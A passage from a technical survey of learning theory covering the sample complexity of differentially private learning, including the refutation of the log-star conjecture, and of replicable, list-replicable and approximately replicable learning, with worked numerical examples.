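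Halfspaces made the conjecture plausible for larger d. *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity* (2014) gives their Littlestone dimension L on a grid with b-bit coordinates in D dimensions as b·D(D − 1)/2. For D = 10 and b = 64, L is 2,880, while d is 11. *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (Karni and Tsfadia, 2026) reports that order D^2.5·log* N examples are enough, where N is the number of values on each axis. This is about 1,600 in the same example, whereas L log L is about 23,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors in both.

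Karni and Tsfadia's learner chooses the coefficients of the halfspace one at a time. For each coefficient, it solves an interior point problem, which works as long as every value between two good values is good. An inexact choice of one coefficient can break this property for the next. For example, the conditions z₂ ≥ z₁ and z₂ ≤ −z₁ are both true at (0, 0). Once the learner has set z₁ = 1, the values z₂ = 1 and z₂ = −1 each satisfy one condition, but 0, which lies between them, satisfies neither. The learner therefore privately relabels the next batch of examples before each step, so that some halfspace with the coefficients chosen so far fits the batch exactly. This reduced the power of D in the number of examples needed to 2.5, from 5.5 in an earlier method with the same dependence on N.

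Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026), in *Invited Open Problem*, asked whether private learning is much harder than ordinary learning. Any class on a real computer is finite, so order log |H| examples are enough to learn it privately, and the known results for natural classes were far closer to d. They also asked whether the log-star conjecture holds.

### Hidden nested sheets

Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) disprove the conjecture in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*. For every L ≥ 4, they construct a finite class with d = 2 and Littlestone dimension L. At α = β = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = m^(−1.1), every private learner for this class, proper or improper, needs order L log L examples. This matches Moran and Yan's upper bound and rules out any upper bound polynomial in d and log L. Stemmer and Tsfadia obtained the initial constructions and proofs through long exchanges with ChatGPT,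 Claude and Gemini, and then simplified them.

The construction starts with a line on a sheet of paper. An instance is a point, and it has label 1 if it lies on the line. Two points determine the line, so d = 2. The construction then adds more sheets, and the line on each added sheet is the previous sheet's line moved up or down by a hidden amount. An instance on an added sheet consists of a point and a list of possible values for the shifts up to that sheet. It has label 1 only if the point lies on that sheet's line and every value in the list is correct.

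Suppose (1, 4) on sheet 1 has label 1, and so does (3, 11) on sheet 2 with a claimed shift of 3. Then the shift must really be 3. Moving the second point down by 3 gives (3, 8) on sheet 1, so the line on sheet 1 is y = 2x + 2 and the line on sheet 2 is y = 2x + 5. Any two positive examples determine the lines on all sheets up to the higher of the two. If three examples can all be positive, labelling the one on the highest sheet and either of the others positive forces the third to be positive, so d stays at 2. But the next sheet's shift is always undetermined, so an adversary can force another mistake on each new sheet, and L grows with the number of sheets.

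This class still takes few examples to learn privately, because the lists let a learner move every point back to sheet 1 and find the line there. Stemmer and Tsfadia prevent this by hiding which sheets the examples come from. The class now has a very large public collection of sheets, each named by a set of words. The examples come from a secret chain of L − 2 sheets in which each set contains the one before. Many chains pass through the same sheet, and a list now lets a learner move a point only to sheets whose sets are contained in the set of its own sheet. From a sheet whose set contains "cat" and "dog", the learner might move a point to the sheet for "cat" alone or the one for "dog" alone, but it can't tell which of them is in the chain. Of any three sheets in the collection, two determine the smallest sheet that contains all three, which keeps d at 2.

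Without privacy, hiding the chain does little harm, since the learner can move its points to the largest sheet in its sample. A private learner can't rely on that sheet, because a single person may have supplied it. The proof turns this into the simpler task of naming any word on the last sheet of the chain. Without privacy, one example is enough for this task, because every word on any sheet of the chain is also on the last.

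Suppose we blank out all examples from one level of the chain and reveal every other sheet. Then (L − 1)⁴ sheets could fill the gap, all equally likely, and no two of them add the same new word. An algorithm run on the blanked data therefore has probability at most 1/(L − 1)⁴ of naming a word that first appears at this level. Restoring the level's j examples multiplies this probability by at most e^j, apart from a small addition that depends on δ. Every word on the last sheet first appears at some level, so for an algorithm that usually succeeds, the probability of naming a word that first appears there must be of order 1/L for at least one level. This takes of order log L examples per level on average, or of order L log L over all L − 2 levels. For δ = 1/m, the same argument gives a lower bound of (L − 2)/4 examples.

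We still need to show that we could use an accurate private learner for the class to find such a word. Given sheet names from the chain, we can make up the lines and shifts, turn the names into labelled examples and train the learner on them. The shifts depend on a hidden number for each sheet, called its *key*. A sheet's key affects only the lines on sheets that share no word with that sheet.

For each sheet in the collection, we try every possible key and check which one makes the learner's output most accurate. If the sheet shares no word with the last sheet of the chain, its key affected the lines in the training data, so the output is accurate only with the true key, and the test finds that key. The last sheet shares words with every sheet in the chain, so its key affected no example, and the test finds that key with a probability below 1 percent. We then discard every sheet whose key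 the test finds, which leaves the last sheet and some others that share a word with it.

Each sheet contains all words that have certain prescribed letters in certain positions. We build a word by choosing, for each position, a letter that one of the remaining sheets prescribes there, or any letter if none does. Each remaining sheet has a word in common with the last one, so the two can't prescribe different letters for the same position, and the finished word is on the last sheet. All of this uses only the learner's output, so it causes no further loss of privacy, and the lower bound for naming a word applies to the learner.

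### Same dimensions, different prices

No formula in d and L can give the number of examples that private learning needs, even roughly, because two classes with the same d and L can need very different numbers. Adding one extra point with a free label to the thresholds on N points raises d from 1 to 2 and L by 1, but hardly changes the number of examples needed. With N about 2⁴⁰⁰¹, this class has d = 2 and L = 4,002, and it needs a number of examples of order log* N, where log* N is 5. The class of hidden sheets with the same d and L needs more than 1,000 examples at ε = 1, even with δ as large as 1/m. As L grows, the number needed for the sheets rises faster than L, while log* N barely changes.

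Stemmer and Tsfadia report that Dharangutte and Sanyal had already found a smaller gap in 2026, by giving classes with identical d and L whose private sample complexities differ by a polynomial factor at the same accuracy and privacy. This ruled out a formula in d and L that is correct up to logarithmic factors, but not one that is correct up to a polynomial. For pure privacy, the representation dimension determines how many examples are needed. *VALG* (2026), a paper about an AI system for research in learning theory, lists finding a quantity that does this for private learning in general as the first part of the open problem by Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia.

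The result matters less for classes that fit into a computer, because the number of sheets, and with it the size of the class, grows like a tower of exponentials in L. Stemmer and Tsfadia give a second, much smaller construction, in which a rule is a word, an instance is a sheet, and the label says whether the sheet contains the word. These classes also have d = 2, and learning them privately takes at least order log log log |H| examples. This triple logarithm is below 3 for 2⁶⁴ rules and reaches 10 only when log₂|H| is 2¹⁰²⁴. The lower bound is far from the upper bound of order log |H|, so how many examples private learning can need for a finite class of small VC dimension remains largely open.

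### Public data and private prediction

These lower bounds apply to learners that treat every example as private and publish a complete rule. A learner that may also use a few public instances, even unlabelled ones, can do much better. It can apply the reduction of Hopkins and colleagues to the public instances, then use the exponential mechanism on the private examples to choose among the resulting rules.

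No private learner can learn thresholds on the real line from private examples alone, but 74 public instances again give 75 candidates. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, about 3,500 private examples are then enough to choose a cut-off with error at most 0.1, with a total chance of failure below 5 percent. The method works for any class of finite VC dimension, because such a class allows only polynomially many labellings of the public instances.

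Here the learner builds the list from the public instances and uses the private labels to choose from it. In some other problems the two kinds of data are interchangeable, and combining them doesn't help. Setlur, Thaker and Ullman (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Public-Private Learning under Distribution Shift*, note that this is true of mean estimation when both kinds have the same distribution, and they extend the known lower bounds to public data from a different distribution.

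A learner can also keep its rule secret and only predict labels for new instances. For a single prediction, a vote is enough. Suppose 3,000 examples of a threshold on the real line are split into 100 batches of 30, and each batch produces its own cut-off and uses it to vote on the new instance's label. The learner then outputs each label with probability proportional to e^(εv/2), where v is the label's number of votes. One person's example can change only one vote. If 90 batches vote for label 1, the learner outputs 1 with probability 98 percent at ε = 0.1. The number of examples needed does not depend on the size of the domain.

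But each answer uses up some privacy, so a fixed sample can support only a limited number. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) removes the limit by learning from the questions too, and protects the people who ask them as well as those in the original sample. For questions drawn from the same distribution as the data, the initial sample needs order d² examples, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of L. The lower bound of Alon and colleagues does not apply, because its proof uses a binary search that needs a published rule that can be evaluated at any point.

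A private learner can also make fewer mistakes by only answering questions when an adversary chooses the instances. If it must publish its whole rule after each of T rounds, its mistakes grow at least in proportion to log T, as Lyu explains, while a learner that only predicts can avoid this growth. Lyu's learner publishes its rules and makes about L^9.5·log T mistakes if the adversary fixes the sequence in advance. The previous bound was doubly exponential in L.

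### Fast learners

The equivalence between private and online learning ignores running time, and it fails for fast algorithms if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In 2024, *Private PAC Learning May Be Harder than Online Learning* extended Bun and Zhandry's work on encrypted thresholds by constructing a class that has a fast online learner making few mistakes but has no fast private learner. Under these assumptions, no general method can turn fast online learners into fast private ones.

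*Differentially Private PAC Learning* describes a method by Gonen, Hazan and Moran that turns purely private learners into online learners. The conversion is fast when the private learner needs very few examples. In 2020 Mark Bun showed that it can't be fast for all purely private learners with polynomial sample sizes, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

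## Replicable learning: the same answer from a fresh sample

A replicable learner's output may depend only slightly on the whole sample, whereas privacy limits only the influence of any one example. If two research teams run the same replicable algorithm on separate samples from the same source, they almost always get exactly the same result. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) introduced this condition in *Reproducibility in Learning*, in response to published findings that nobody could repeat. They cite the biotechnology company Amgen, which tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in haematology and oncology and succeeded with six. They called the property reproducibility, but later work calls it *replicability*, because reproducibility usually means getting the same result from the same data.

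Let A(S; r) be the output of an algorithm A on the sample S and a string r of random bits. The algorithm is *ρ-replicable* if, for every distribution D,

Pr[A(S; r) = A(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S and S′ are independent samples from D and both runs use the same random string r. The two outputs must be identical, so closeness does not count. An algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly replicable, so the definition matters only for algorithms that are also accurate.

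Gaussian elimination already learns parities on uniform n-bit inputs replicably. With n + 5 examples, it finds the hidden parity with probability above 31/32, so two runs both find it, and therefore agree, at least 93 percent of the time. Thresholds are harder because the usual learner almost never outputs the same cut-off twice.

### Why the runs must share random bits

Suppose the two runs share no random bits, and the algorithm must estimate a coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 from 100 tosses. Dixon, Pavan and colleagues (2023) show in *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* that every such algorithm has some coin for which no single accurate estimate comes up in at least two thirds of its runs.

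Take 401 coins whose probabilities of heads are 0.300, 0.301, and so on up to 0.700. For two neighbouring coins, the distributions of the results of 100 tosses differ by at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 in total variation. If the algorithm answers v for one coin with probability 2/3, it also answers v for the next coin with probability at least 0.56. Any other answer for the next coin then has probability less than 2/3, so its standard answer is v too. All 401 coins therefore have the same standard answer, but no number is within 0.1 of both 0.3 and 0.7. The same argument works for more tosses if the coins are more closely spaced.

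Random bits that each run draws for itself don't help, because the argument uses only the probabilities of the outputs. If the runs share a random string r, the standard answer may depend on r. For each r, the answer must still change at some probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.7, and coins near that point get inconsistent answers. But the point moves with r, so it is unlikely to be near the actual coin's probability. Dixon and colleagues use log₂(k/β) shared bits, rounded up, to estimate k coins at once with failure probability β. At β = 0.05, that is 5 bits for one coin and 15 for a thousand.

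### Rounding to a random grid

Impagliazzo and colleagues estimate a mean to within τ as follows:

1. Estimate the mean from the sample to within some τ′ much smaller than τ.
2. Divide the line into cells of width w, with the position of the first boundary chosen by the shared random bits.
3. Output the midpoint of the cell that contains the estimate.

If each run's estimate is within τ′ of the true value, the output is off by at most τ′ + w/2. The two estimates then differ by at most 2τ′, so a boundary falls between them with probability at most 2τ′/w. For τ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, we can take w = 0.185 and τ′ = 0.0074. Suppose the estimates are 0.4212 and 0.4269. If the first boundary is at 0.05, the next ones are at 0.235, 0.42 and 0.605, and both runs output 0.5125. If the first boundary is at 0.055, there is another at 0.425, and the runs output 0.3325 and 0.5175. A boundary separates the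 estimates like this with probability at most 0.08, which leaves 0.02 of ρ for estimates that miss by more than τ′.

By Hoeffding's inequality, estimates this precise take about 48,000 tosses, compared with 265 for an ordinary estimate with the same 1 percent chance of failure. Fewer tosses are enough, because most pairs of estimates are much closer together than 2τ′. With 2,000 tosses, the average gap is about 0.013, and a boundary separates the two estimates only 7 percent of the time. In both calculations, though, the gap has to shrink in proportion to τρ, so the number of samples is of order 1/(τ²ρ²) instead of 1/τ², which is 10,000 instead of 100 if we ignore constants.

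The extra factor of 1/ρ² is unavoidable. Suppose an algorithm only has to say whether a coin's probability of heads is at least ½ + τ or at most ½ − τ, and may give either answer in between. For a fixed random string r, the chance of the answer "high" rises continuously from near 0 to near 1 as the coin's probability rises from ½ − τ to ½ + τ, so it equals ½ at some point. An algorithm can't reliably distinguish coins within about 1/√m of that point using m tosses, so two runs on such a coin disagree with a constant probability. Whatever r is, a coin chosen at random between ½ − τ and ½ + τ falls within this range with probability of order 1/(τ√m). So ρ is at least of this order, and m is at least of order 1/(τ²ρ²).

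Rounding every answer in this way makes any statistical-query algorithm replicable. The obvious method for k queries allows each one a disagreement probability of ρ/k, which multiplies the number of samples each query needs by k². *Replicable Composition* (Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues, 2026) shows that k problems that each take m samples can be solved together with about km samples, up to logarithmic factors, if all the problems are known in advance. The algorithm coordinates its answers so that disagreements between runs tend to happen together. The conjunction learner's 20 queries are known in advance, so together they need about 20 times as many samples as one query, rather than 400 times as many. If each problem may depend on the earlier answers, order k²m samples are necessary, whereas differential privacy has no such gap between the two cases.

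### Heavy hitters and half-spaces

Suppose an algorithm has to list the products that make up at least 20 percent of all sales, and one product makes up exactly 20 percent. Its share of a random sample is above 20 percent about half the time, so two runs often disagree about it. To find such *heavy hitters* replicably, Impagliazzo and colleagues collect candidates from a first sample and estimate their shares from a second, larger one. They then use the shared bits to choose a random cut-off between, for example, 15 and 25 percent. The runs agree unless the cut-off falls very close to some candidate's share. For a cut-off between v − c and v + c, this takes on the order of 1/(ρc(v − c))² samples, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, with ρ = 0.1, that is about 1.8 million samples, regardless of the number of products.

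The same method turns weak replicability into strong replicability. For most random strings, a 0.01-replicable algorithm has one output that it gives nearly every time. We choose a few strings, run the algorithm with each on many batches of data, and return the recurring output of the first string that has one. Reaching a given ρ this way takes about 1/ρ² times as many samples.

For half-spaces, Impagliazzo and colleagues assume a margin, so that every example lies at least some distance μ from the boundary. The learner adds up the examples, counting those with label 0 negatively, and uses the sum as the direction of its half-space. This rule is only slightly better than guessing, but two samples give sums that are close together, and the learner rounds the sum before using it. In n dimensions, a grid of cubes has so much surface that nearby points often fall into different cubes. The learner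 therefore uses a *foam*, a division of space into cells that repeat in the same pattern as cubes but have far less surface. A replicable form of boosting then combines many weak rules into an accurate one. The number of examples is of order

n^(10/9) / (μ^(76/9) ρ^(20/9) α^(28/9)),

up to logarithmic factors. For n = 100 and the other three quantities at 0.1, that is about 10¹⁶, so the theorem shows that replicable learning is possible here but gives no practical method. Rounding to a foam is also slow. A second rounding method runs in polynomial time but needs more examples.

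### Between privacy and replicability

Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023), in *Stability is Stable*, show how to turn replicable algorithms into differentially private ones and vice versa. To make a replicable algorithm private, we run it on many separate batches and privately select the most common output, as with a globally stable learner, but we use the same random string for every batch. We repeat this for a few strings, because an occasional string has no standard output. This takes only on the order of log(1/δ)/ε batches, up to a factor that depends on β. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, log(1/δ)/ε is 138.

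Going from privacy to replicability takes more work. Privacy limits how much the output distribution changes when one example changes, but a fresh sample changes all m examples. Group privacy alone would allow the probability of an output to change by a factor of e^(εm). For random samples, the individual changes partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, and the exponent is only of order ε√m. An algorithm with ε of order ρ/√m, up to a logarithmic factor, and a sufficiently small δ therefore has nearly the same output distribution on two fresh samples.

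The runs still have to pick the same output from these two similar distributions, which they can do by *correlated sampling*. The shared bits supply a sequence of pairs, each containing a random possible output and a random height between 0 and 1. Each run takes the first output whose height is below the probability that its own distribution gives that output. Suppose one run's distribution on three outputs is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other's is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The runs disagree only if the first pair that either run accepts is one that the other rejects, which has probability 0.2/1.1, or about 18 percent. In general, if the total variation distance is t, they disagree with probability at most 2t/(1 + t).

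Suppose a private algorithm uses m₀ examples at ε = 1. To reduce ε to the ρ/√m needed here, we collect m examples and run the algorithm on m₀ of them chosen at random. Each example is then used with probability m₀/m, so ε falls to about m₀/m. Setting this equal to ρ/√m gives m = m₀²/ρ², up to logarithmic factors.

No general conversion can avoid the squaring. One example is the problem of estimating the probability of heads for each of k coins to within a small constant, when each sample consists of one toss of every coin.

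| Condition on the algorithm | Order of samples, up to logarithmic factors | At k = 10,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| None | log k | 9 |
| Approximate privacy | √k | 100 |
| Replicability | k | 10,000 |

The last row follows from comparing the estimates with the sample. We choose the coins' probabilities at random and rescale each estimate to lie between −1 and 1. For each coin, we multiply the estimate by the difference between the total of its m tosses and the expected total, then add the products over all coins. Accurate estimates must depend on the tosses, so the sum averages at least k/10. If we use the differences from an independent second sample instead, the sum varies only by chance, and its size is at most about 2√(km). But a replicable algorithm would have given the same estimates on the second sample, so the two sums must be of similar size. Hence √(km) is at least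 of order k, and so is m.

The same idea gives a lower bound for agnostic learning. Suppose the class shatters d points, and the label of each point is the toss of a separate coin with unknown bias. The learner has to find out which way most of the coins lean. Doing so replicably takes about d tosses of each coin, and each example gives one toss of one coin. Every class of VC dimension d therefore needs order d² examples for replicable agnostic learning, up to logarithmic factors, while ordinary learning needs order d.

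Converting a private algorithm into a replicable one and back can improve its privacy. This gives the direct conversion from weak to strong privacy that Bun, Livni and Moran had left as an open problem. It works for every problem with finitely many possible outputs, but it roughly squares the number of examples needed.

Correlated sampling may have to search an enormous set of outputs, and an example from cryptography suggests that no method can make it fast in general. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt. In some schemes, anyone can also turn an encryption of a bit into a fresh random encryption of the same bit. Suppose the sample consists of random encryptions of one unknown bit, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit. An algorithm can do this quickly and privately by re-encrypting one randomly chosen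 record. A fast replicable algorithm would let an attacker break the encryption. The attacker could run the algorithm on many encryptions of 0 to get its standard answer, then do the same for 1 with the same random string. To decrypt an encrypted bit, the attacker would re-encrypt it many times, run the algorithm on the results with that same string, and see which standard answer comes out.

Some such assumption is necessary. Bun and colleagues prove that if one-way functions do not exist, correlated sampling can always be fast.

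### Which classes have a replicable learner

A replicable learner can be converted into a private one, and only classes with finite Littlestone dimension L have private learners. Conversely, Bun and colleagues give a replicable learner for every class with finite L. So a two-label class can be learned replicably exactly when L is finite. Thresholds on the real line have infinite L, so they can't be learned replicably, even with unlimited examples. Rounding fails for them because the runs must use a grid chosen before any data are drawn, and D may place all its probability between two neighbouring grid lines, however close they are.

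Converting a private learner into a replicable one greatly reduced the number of examples needed for thresholds on N points. Impagliazzo and colleagues had a replicable method for approximate medians, a closely related problem, whose sample size contained the factor (3/τ²)^(log* N). At τ = 0.1 and N = 2⁶⁴, where log* N is 5, that factor is 2.4 × 10¹². Bun and colleagues converted a private learner and got a sample size of order (log* N)³/(α²ρ²), up to logarithmic factors. For the same N, (log* N)³ is 125. Their bound for general classes is of order L¹²/(α²ρ²). Starting instead from the private learner of Moran and Yan, which needs order L log L examples, gives a bound of order L²/(α²ρ²) for finite classes, again up to logarithmic factors. At L = 10, this reduces the factor that depends on L from 10¹² to 100.

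### Short lists instead of shared bits

Two teams may be unable to share random bits, for example because nobody recorded them. The natural goal is then global stability, which requires the learner to output some particular rule with at least a fixed probability η. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) proved in *Replicability and stability in learning* that repetition cannot, in general, raise η from 1 percent to 99 percent, although it can when the runs share bits.

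A learner can instead confine its outputs to a short list. A *list-replicable* learner has, for each distribution, a fixed list of accurate rules, and as its sample grows it outputs a member of the list with probability as close to 1 as we like. To make a stable learner list-replicable, we run it on many batches and output any rule whose frequency is close to η or higher. At most about 1/η rules can be that frequent. Chase and colleagues prove that the largest possible η for a class is 1 divided by its shortest possible list length. So if a class has a learner with η = 0.31 at every accuracy, the list has at most three rules, and there are learners with η arbitrarily close to 1/3.

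For a single coin, two answers are enough. The algorithm estimates the probability of heads to within 0.05 and rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.1. If the true value is 0.42, the answer is 0.4 or 0.5. For two coins, rounding each estimate separately divides the possible pairs into squares, and four answers are possible near a corner where four squares meet. Dixon and colleagues instead use a pattern like a brick wall, in which each row is shifted so that at most three bricks meet at any point. For k coins, a similar pattern leaves at most k + 1 answers.

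Topology shows that two answers are not enough for two coins. Each pair of probabilities is a point in a square, coloured according to the answer that the algorithm gives most often for that pair. No colour can touch two opposite sides of the square, because one answer cannot be accurate both for a coin that never lands heads and for one that always does. If at most two colours met at every point, the borders between colours would never fork. Separate lines and loops would then divide the square, as in a pattern of stripes, and some colour would reach from one side to the opposite side. So some point has three colours arbitrarily close to it. Pairs of coins with nearly the same probabilities produce almost the same distribution of tosses, so the list at that point must include all three answers.

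For learning, each point represents a distribution over correctly labelled instances. Suppose a class can label three instances in every possible way. The six distributions that give only one instance, always with the same label, are the corners of an octahedron, and mixtures of them that never give an instance both labels fill its surface. Opposite corners give the same instance different labels, so no rule is accurate for both, and again three colours must meet somewhere. Chase and colleagues prove that learning all labellings of d points takes a list of exactly d rules, so every class needs a list at least as long as its VC dimension.

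This argument applied only when the allowed error α was below 1/d. For larger α, the best general bound was about d/2. *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (2026) proves the bound d for every α below 1/2. For finite domains, *Simplicial covering dimension of extremal concept classes* (2025) defines a topological dimension that always equals the list length minus one.

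The list length is finite exactly when the Littlestone dimension L is finite, but the two numbers can be very different. Thresholds on N points need a list of only two rules, although their Littlestone dimension is about log₂ N. A proper learner, whose output must belong to the class, may need a longer list. For the class of single points on s points, a proper learner needs a list of s − 1 rules, while a learner that may output any rule needs only two.

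### The price of exact agreement

For a finite class H with clean labels, Bun and colleagues use the shared random bits to choose a cut-off between 0 and about α and to put the rules of H in random order. The learner outputs the first rule whose error rate on the sample is below the cut-off. Two samples give slightly different sets of acceptable rules. The outputs differ only if the first rule that is acceptable on at least one sample is not acceptable on both, which is unlikely if the two sets are nearly the same.

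The random cut-off makes large differences between the sets unlikely. Suppose we choose it from a constant multiple of log|H| equally spaced values. The number of acceptable rules never exceeds |H|, so as the cut-off rises, that number can grow by a noticeable percentage at only about log|H| of the steps. At most values, then, relatively few rules are close to the cut-off. The sample must be large enough to distinguish neighbouring values, which are about α/log|H| apart. Error rates near α fluctuate by about √(α/m), so the sample size m must be of order (log|H|)²/α. Making the learner ρ-replicable multiplies this by about 1/ρ². Banihashem and colleagues show that a smaller failure probability β adds only order log(1/β)/α. The learner tests the replicable rule on fresh examples and, in the rare case that the rule fails, outputs an ordinary learner's rule instead.

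Ordinary learning needs only order log|H| examples for fixed α and β, and until 2026 no stronger lower bound was known for replicable learning from clean labels. Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* that some classes need order (log|H|)^(3/2)/α examples, up to logarithmic factors. In their example, the domain is d separate circles, and a rule labels half of each circle 1, starting from a hidden point.

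A rough calculation shows where the power 3/2 comes from. With m examples, the learner can locate each hidden point to within about d/m of a circle. If its estimates may be off by α per circle on average, together they may move within a d-dimensional ball of radius about α√d. Nearly all the ball's volume lies in a shell of thickness about α/√d just inside its surface. A fresh sample shifts the d estimates in random directions, which together moves them outwards or inwards by about d/m. The probability that this pushes them out of the ball is about d/m divided by α/√d, which is d^(3/2)/(αm). To keep this below ρ, the learner needs m of order d^(3/2)/(αρ). For d = 100 and α = ρ = 0.1, that is 100,000 examples, against about 1,000 without replicability.

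Larsen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only this many samples on their example, up to logarithmic factors, so a stronger lower bound would need a different class. They conjecture that the number of samples can grow as 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ² for every finite class, but they are undecided whether the right power of log|H| is 3/2 or 2.

### Agreeing on most inputs

The Littlestone dimension matters only if the outputs have to be identical everywhere. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2026) relax this requirement in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*. A learner is *approximately replicable* if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the rules from two runs disagree on at most a fraction γ of the distribution. It is *pointwise replicable* if, for each fixed instance, the rules from two runs give the same label with probability at least 1 − ρ.

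If the labels are clean, any accurate learner is approximately replicable, because two rules with error at most α disagree on at most 2α of the inputs. But the condition must hold on every distribution, including noisy ones. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every rule is equally good, and an ordinary learner fits the noise in its sample, so two runs may disagree on half of the inputs.

To prevent this, Hopkins and colleagues train on the order of 1/ρ² ordinary learners, each on a separate batch. For each instance, the shared bits supply a random cut-off between 0 and 1, and the prediction is 1 if the share of learners voting for 1 exceeds it. With 100 learners, the shares in two runs differ by at most about 0.056 on average, so the runs disagree on any given instance less than 6 percent of the time. Very common instances need separate treatment, because an unlucky cut-off for one of them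 could spoil a large share of the predictions.

The number of examples now depends on the VC dimension d. No exactly replicable algorithm can learn thresholds on the real line, but approximate replicability needs only order 1/γ² + 1/(ρ²α²) examples for them, even in the agnostic setting. When α, ρ and γ are all 0.1, that is about 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. The table below gives the agnostic bounds for general classes, up to logarithmic factors. Its last column also ignores constants and uses α = ρ = 0.1.

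| What two runs must agree on | Order of labelled examples | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | d/α² | 10⁵ |
| The label of any one instance | d/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴) | 1.1 × 10⁷ |
| The whole rule, given shared unlabelled data | d²/(ρ²α²) | 10¹⁰ |

For large d, the factor 1/ρ² in the second row is necessary for every class. Shared random bits also remain necessary. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, for any class with d at least 2, no deterministic learner can be accurate and also produce hypotheses that agree on half of the inputs in 99 percent of pairs of runs.

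In the last row, the outputs are identical, but the two runs also share order d/α unlabelled instances. As in private learning with public data, the learner uses these instances to build a finite list of candidate rules, then applies a replicable learner for finite classes to the list. The logarithm of the list's length is about d, so the learner needs about d² examples. The shared instances act as a grid that fits D. So identical outputs are impossible for some classes of finite VC dimension because the runs otherwise have no common information about D. Hopkins and colleagues show that for some classes the number of shared instances cannot be much below d/α, even if they are labelled.
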